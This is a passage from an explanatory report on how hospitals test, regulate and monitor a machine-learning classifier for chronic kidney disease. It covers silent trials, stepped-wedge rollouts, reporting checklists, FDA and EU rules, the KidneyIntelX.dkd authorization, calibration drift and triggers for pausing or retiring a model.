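Adding an ACR test to a patient's existing urine sample costs little and is easy to reverse, so a laboratory can reasonably automate it, as Valencia did, if patients know about it and can refuse. A doctor's time is better spent reviewing diagnoses, prescriptions and referrals, which change how a person is treated for years. Créon similarly advises that the next version of the Stockholm alerts should show a recommendation when someone can act on it, and that acting on it should take minimal effort.

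## Testing in live use, approval and monitoring

A classifier can do well in every test on old records and still fail in a clinic, so the remaining checks use live patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of heart drugs, puts them in this order: a silent trial, a small clinical evaluation, a randomized trial and then surveillance.

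| Stage | What happens | What it can newly reveal | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The model scores live patients, but clinicians do not see the scores | Late results, unit errors, number of flags | What doctors and patients do with a flag |
| Supervised pilot | A few doctors see the flags, and the project team reviews each one | Misread flags, overrides, extra work | Rare harms, and whether more people get a diagnosis |
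| Randomized or stepped rollout | Chance decides which clinics get the flags, or when | The effect on testing, diagnosis and treatment | Changes after the trial ends |
| Monitoring | The hospital keeps checking the model in routine use | Drift in patients, tests and treatment | The outcomes of people nobody tests |

### Running the model silently

A silent trial measures what old records don't show, including missing inputs, processing delays and the number of alerts (*Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*).

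Test results in old records may not have been available when the doctor saw the patient. Suppose a patient gives blood and urine at 9:00 and sees the doctor at 9:10. The laboratory reports the creatinine that afternoon and the ACR the next day, but the archive files both under the date of the visit. A developer working from old records will therefore assume that the model would have both results during the visit. To use the model in the clinic, the hospital would have to run it when the results arrive, or retrain it on results from earlier visits.

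Unit errors also appear quickly. If a laboratory sends the ACR in milligrams per millimole to software that expects milligrams per gram, every value will be about nine times too low. The 60-year-old man in the earlier KFRE example, with an eGFR of 40 and an ACR of 200, would get a five-year risk of 2.4% instead of 6.2%. He would fall below the referral threshold, so there would be no alert for anyone to question.

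The third thing is alert volume. A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 18% of people when prevalence is 10%. A group of clinics that sees 500 eligible patients a day would get 90 flags, 45 of them false. It is better to learn the alert volume before doctors start ignoring the flags.

Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, ran a silent trial of a model that predicts length of stay. Over six months of 2024, the software stored its predictions for 1,052 heart admissions without showing them to doctors, and the researchers scored them month by month (*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*). A British chest X-ray project also used a silent trial to choose its software's settings and prepare its safety documents (*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for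 optimised lung cancer detection*).

CKD predictions are harder to check than length-of-stay predictions, because a hospital's records show how long each patient stayed but show CKD only if someone ordered the tests. Doctors don't see the predictions during a silent trial, so the predictions don't prompt tests. The researchers therefore have to invite a random sample of flagged and unflagged patients for testing. Anyone with an abnormal result needs a repeat test at least three months later, so a trial with six months of predictions takes nine months or more. The team may also find a patient with a very low eGFR who has had no follow-up, so the protocol should specify when to alert the patient's doctor.

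In the United States, an ethics board can usually review a silent study quickly, but the board must also decide whether the software is a medical device (*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*).

### From a pilot to a rollout in random order

*High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent trial cannot measure changes in workload or clinical decisions. Doctors see the flags in a pilot, so it can measure these changes. It might show that they read "18% risk" as a diagnosis, or that explaining the result takes up half the appointment.

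Pilots are too small to rule out uncommon harms. If none of 300 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. The pilot in San Juan de Alicante had only one center and no comparison group, which are typical limits at this stage.

Hospitals rarely switch on software everywhere at once, so they can test it by randomizing the order in which clinics get it. This design is called a stepped-wedge trial. For example, 12 clinics might work without flags for four months. Three randomly chosen clinics then switch the flags on, and three more follow every four months until all 12 have them. While only some clinics have flags, researchers can compare clinics with and without them in the same months. This separates the effect of the flags from general trends such as the growing use of SGLT2 inhibitors. Because confirming chronic kidney disease takes at least three months, the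 researchers should assign each case to the period of the patient's first test.

When researchers randomize clinics, the number of clinics matters more than the number of patients, because patients at the same clinic tend to get similar care. Suppose researchers randomize 12 clinics of 500 patients each, and differences between clinics account for 5% of the variation in testing. Those 6,000 patients give about as much statistical precision as 230 individually randomized patients. A stepped rollout recovers some of the lost precision, because each clinic is also compared with itself before and after it joins the rollout.

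### What the reporting checklists cover

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item reporting checklist for studies that develop or test a prediction model. Researchers who follow it report where and when they collected the data, who was eligible, how they defined the outcome and measured the predictors, how they chose the sample size and handled missing values, and how well the model performed, including its calibration. They also describe their approach to fairness and say whether others can get the data, code and model.

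DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline, covers the pilot stage with 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers report the intended use, the users and their training, how the software fits into clinical work, any changes to the software during the study, how often doctors followed its advice, and errors and harms. For randomized trials, *TRIAGE* points to the companion guidelines SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI.

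A complete checklist makes a study easier to judge but does not make it good. For the UCI dataset, a developer could satisfy the eligibility item by stating that nobody recorded how the hospital chose the patients. That would be honest but would not make the model more usable. PROBAST+AI, which reviewers use to rate the risk of bias, is closer to a measure of quality. Reviewers cannot use either checklist to detect that a hospital has connected the wrong data column to the model.

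### When US rules treat the software as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from 29 January, explains a legal exemption for software that passes all four of these tests:

1. It does not analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as an ECG trace.
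2. It works from medical information, such as a diagnosis or a finished laboratory result.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Models that analyze retinal photographs or ECGs fail the first criterion for the exemption, so they are medical devices. A phone app that reads a urine strip for a patient is also a device, because the exemption covers only software for professionals. A reminder that a patient with diabetes is due for a urine test can meet all four criteria.

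A classifier that uses laboratory values from the record falls in between. A single risk figure may count as a specific output and fail the third test. But FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on software that meets the other tests and gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. One of FDA's examples is software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A five-year forecast of kidney disease looks very similar. FDA would still oversee the cardiovascular software if it predicted events in the next 24 hours.

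The fourth test is hard for machine-learning software to pass. FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe the method and training data in plain language, report the validation results, and show the doctor which of the patient's values are missing or unexpected. One of its examples of a device is a mammography tool whose developer did not adequately disclose the inputs or the key variables behind each recommendation. Software that displayed only "probability of CKD: 99%" would probably fail for the same reason.

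Software that passes does not go through FDA review, so a hospital's own silent trial may be the only independent check it ever gets.

### Europe's device law and the AI Act

EU law has no equivalent exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Software that a company sells for diagnosing or predicting disease is a device under Regulation 2017/745, or under Regulation 2017/746 if it is a laboratory diagnostic. Both regulations already apply. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs an assessment by an independent organization called a notified body.

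That requirement also matters under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* explains that an AI system counts as high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs third-party assessment. High-risk systems must also meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

Those requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). The dates now in force are in European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026:

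| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses that the Act lists separately, in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate |

The last date applies to most AI-enabled medical devices and laboratory diagnostics, according to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*. The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management.

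The rules could change again before 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that a European Parliament committee has approved its own version, but the proposal is not yet law.

### What FDA accepted for KidneyIntelX.dkd

Renalytix's KidneyIntelX.dkd is a prognostic blood test. Its random forest combines the levels of three proteins, which Renalytix measures in its own laboratory, with urea nitrogen, the ACR and a measure of blood sugar control. The test sorts patients into low, moderate or high risk of losing at least 40% of their eGFR within five years.

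Renalytix applied for FDA authorization of its kidney disease test in August 2020 and received it in June 2023, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN200052*. By then, doctors had used an earlier version on about 10,000 US patients (Fierce Biotech's *Renalytix scores long-awaited FDA de novo nod for AI-powered kidney disease test*). Renalytix could offer that version without authorization because a single laboratory made and ran it.

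The clinical evidence in FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for KidneyIntelX.dkd* came from stored blood samples from 657 people with type 2 diabetes and existing CKD. Their median age was 72, and all the samples came from one biobank that recruited at ten sites.

| Risk level | Patients | Recorded declines | Estimated five-year rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 374 | 17 | 5.9% (3.6–9.4%) |
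| Moderate | 228 | 38 | 21.5% (15.9–28.6%) |
| High | 55 | 23 | 66.9% (49.3–83.5%) |

The three risk levels clearly separate the patients, but 17 of the 78 whose kidney function declined were at the low level. If everyone without a recorded decline is counted as stable, the levels have an AUROC of about 0.73, close to the 0.74–0.77 that Tangri and colleagues report for the test.

The high-risk rate is the least certain. Only 23 of the 55 patients had a recorded decline, and the 66.9% comes from a statistical adjustment for people whose follow-up ended early. If death ended follow-up for some of them, the adjustment overstates the risk, as happens with the KFRE. Results by subgroup were similar but often imprecise. For example, the interval for the 13 high-risk patients with an eGFR of 60 or more ran from 19.5% to 81.6%.

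Renalytix also simulated errors in all six inputs and counted a patient as affected if more than 5% of the simulated results fell in a different risk level. With errors of up to 10%, 31% of moderate-risk patients were affected, though nobody moved between low and high risk. The risk levels still predicted decline after adjustment for eGFR, ACR and other risk factors. However, the summary contains no direct comparison with the KFRE and no evidence that using the test improves patients' health.

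FDA explicitly excluded screening and diagnosis from the authorized uses, and its reasoning on risk would not apply to them. It considered a falsely low result a small risk because the patient already has a diagnosis and stays under a doctor's care, but in screening the same error can leave a person without care for the disease.

### Monitoring, step by step

Suppose the classifier from the silent trial goes live and scores 1,000 patients a month. It should flag about 180, and doctors test 62% of them, the rate for creatinine in the Stockholm trial. The hospital would then check five things, from the quickest to the slowest:

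1. **Inputs.** Each week, the hospital counts the missing values and calculates the median of every input. If the median ACR drops from 12 to 1.4, the units have almost certainly changed. A slower shift matters too, such as the doubling of missing urea results at Jin and colleagues' hospital.
2. **Flag rate.** Chance alone will rarely take the monthly count outside 144 to 216. A count of 250 calls for an explanation, and nobody has to wait for test results to see it.
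3. **Positive predictive value.** About 112 flagged patients get tested. If half have CKD, the 95% interval for one month runs from 41% to 59%, so only a large fall will show quickly.
4. **Calibration.** The hospital compares the number of confirmed cases with the sum of the predicted risks. This requires testing a random sample of unflagged people as well.
5. **Groups.** The hospital repeats each check by age, sex and ethnicity. A group that makes up 5% of patients gets about nine flags and five or six tests a month. Even a full year of results leaves an interval of about 12 points on either side.

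As with subgroup tests, checking many measures produces false alarms. Testing 20 measures a month at the usual 5% level produces about 12 a year. Limits of three standard errors, which give the range of 144 to 216 above, reduce that to fewer than one a year.

### Why calibration is so hard to monitor

Suppose the laboratory installs a new creatinine analyzer on 1 January and the model starts to overestimate risk. Patients flagged in January have their first test by February and a repeat in May. The hospital therefore doesn't have confirmed results for the full January group until around the end of May, after the model has raised about 900 flags.

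The share of flagged people with an abnormal first result is known much sooner. If repeat tests usually confirm the same share of these abnormal results (64% in San Juan), first results give an early estimate of how many cases will be confirmed.

Treatment can also make an unchanged model look worse. Some patients start a renin–angiotensin inhibitor at the first abnormal result, and the drug lowers their ACR. Suppose 100 flagged people have a raised first ACR, 70 of them have lasting disease, and all 70 start the drug before the repeat test. If the drug brings one in five of them below the cutoff, the hospital will confirm 56 cases instead of 70.

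The distortion is more dangerous for a forecasting model. Suppose a group of patients has a 6% five-year risk of kidney failure without treatment. The model predicts this correctly, doctors treat everyone above a 5% threshold, and the drug cuts the risk by a third. Then 4% develop kidney failure, so the model seems to overpredict. If the hospital recalibrated the model to this result, it would predict a 4% risk for similar patients. Because that is below the threshold, doctors would not treat them, and 6% would develop kidney failure.

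The hospital should record when each patient starts a relevant drug, and should not recalibrate a forecast on treated patients as if they were untreated. In a stepped rollout, the clinics still waiting to turn on the flags are the best comparison, but only until the last one turns them on. After that, researchers have to estimate the untreated risk, which requires assumptions about why some patients got the drug and others did not.

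### Models that degraded or that hospitals switched off

There seems to be no published case of a hospital withdrawing a CKD screening classifier, probably because few are in routine use. The closest example in kidney care is the race-based 2009 eGFR equation, which American hospitals began replacing after 2021.

Drift is better documented for acute kidney injury. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models on admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them over the following nine years. All seven came to overpredict risk as the rate of kidney injury changed, but they kept their ability to rank patients, so monitoring AUROC alone would have missed the problem. The regression models got steadily worse, while the random forest and the neural network stayed closer to the observed rates.

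The best-known withdrawal involved a widely used alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alert off in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients and caused false alerts.

That model had also performed poorly before the pandemic. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 earlier admissions to the same hospital. Its AUROC was 0.63, against the 0.76–0.83 its developer had reported. It raised an alert in 18% of admissions and still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. A silent trial could have revealed this before any doctor saw an alert.

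### When to recalibrate, pause or retire a model

Tangri and colleagues call for routine updates, quality control and standard protocols for maintaining models, but they do not set numerical triggers. A hospital should set its own triggers before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the model. The numbers below are judgments, and a hospital could reasonably choose others.

| What monitoring finds | Action |
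|---|---|
| A wrong unit, a lost input or an unexplained jump in flags | Pause the same day, repair the data feed and rescore everyone affected |
| Ranking holds, but confirmed cases differ from predictions by more than a fifth, with at least 100 cases | Recalibrate on laboratory-confirmed outcomes |
| Risks are wrong in one group only | Stop using the scores for that group and test its members by the guideline's risk list |
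| AUROC falls by more than 0.05, and recalibration does not restore the net benefit | Retire the model, or retrain it and start again with a silent trial |
| The risk list finds as many cases with the same number of tests | Retire the model |
| The laboratory changes its eGFR equation or the guideline changes the definition of CKD | Recheck the model before the change takes effect |

The 100-case minimum prevents frequent small corrections, which mostly reflect chance variation. A recalibrated model is also a new version, so it should run silently for a few weeks before doctors see its results. In the United States, changing an authorized device can require another FDA review unless the agency has already agreed to a plan for such changes.

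If a hospital pauses the model, it needs another way to choose whom to test, and for CKD it can use the list of risk groups. Afterwards, the patients who most need attention are those the faulty version wrongly scored as low risk, because they never got an alert. To find them, the hospital needs a log of every patient's inputs, score and model version.

Monitoring also costs money, mostly for testing people the model did not flag. A hospital that will not pay for those tests cannot find out how many cases the model misses, which is reason enough to retire the model. When a hospital retires a model, it should mark the old scores in its records as obsolete so that doctors do not rely on them and developers do not train the next model on them.
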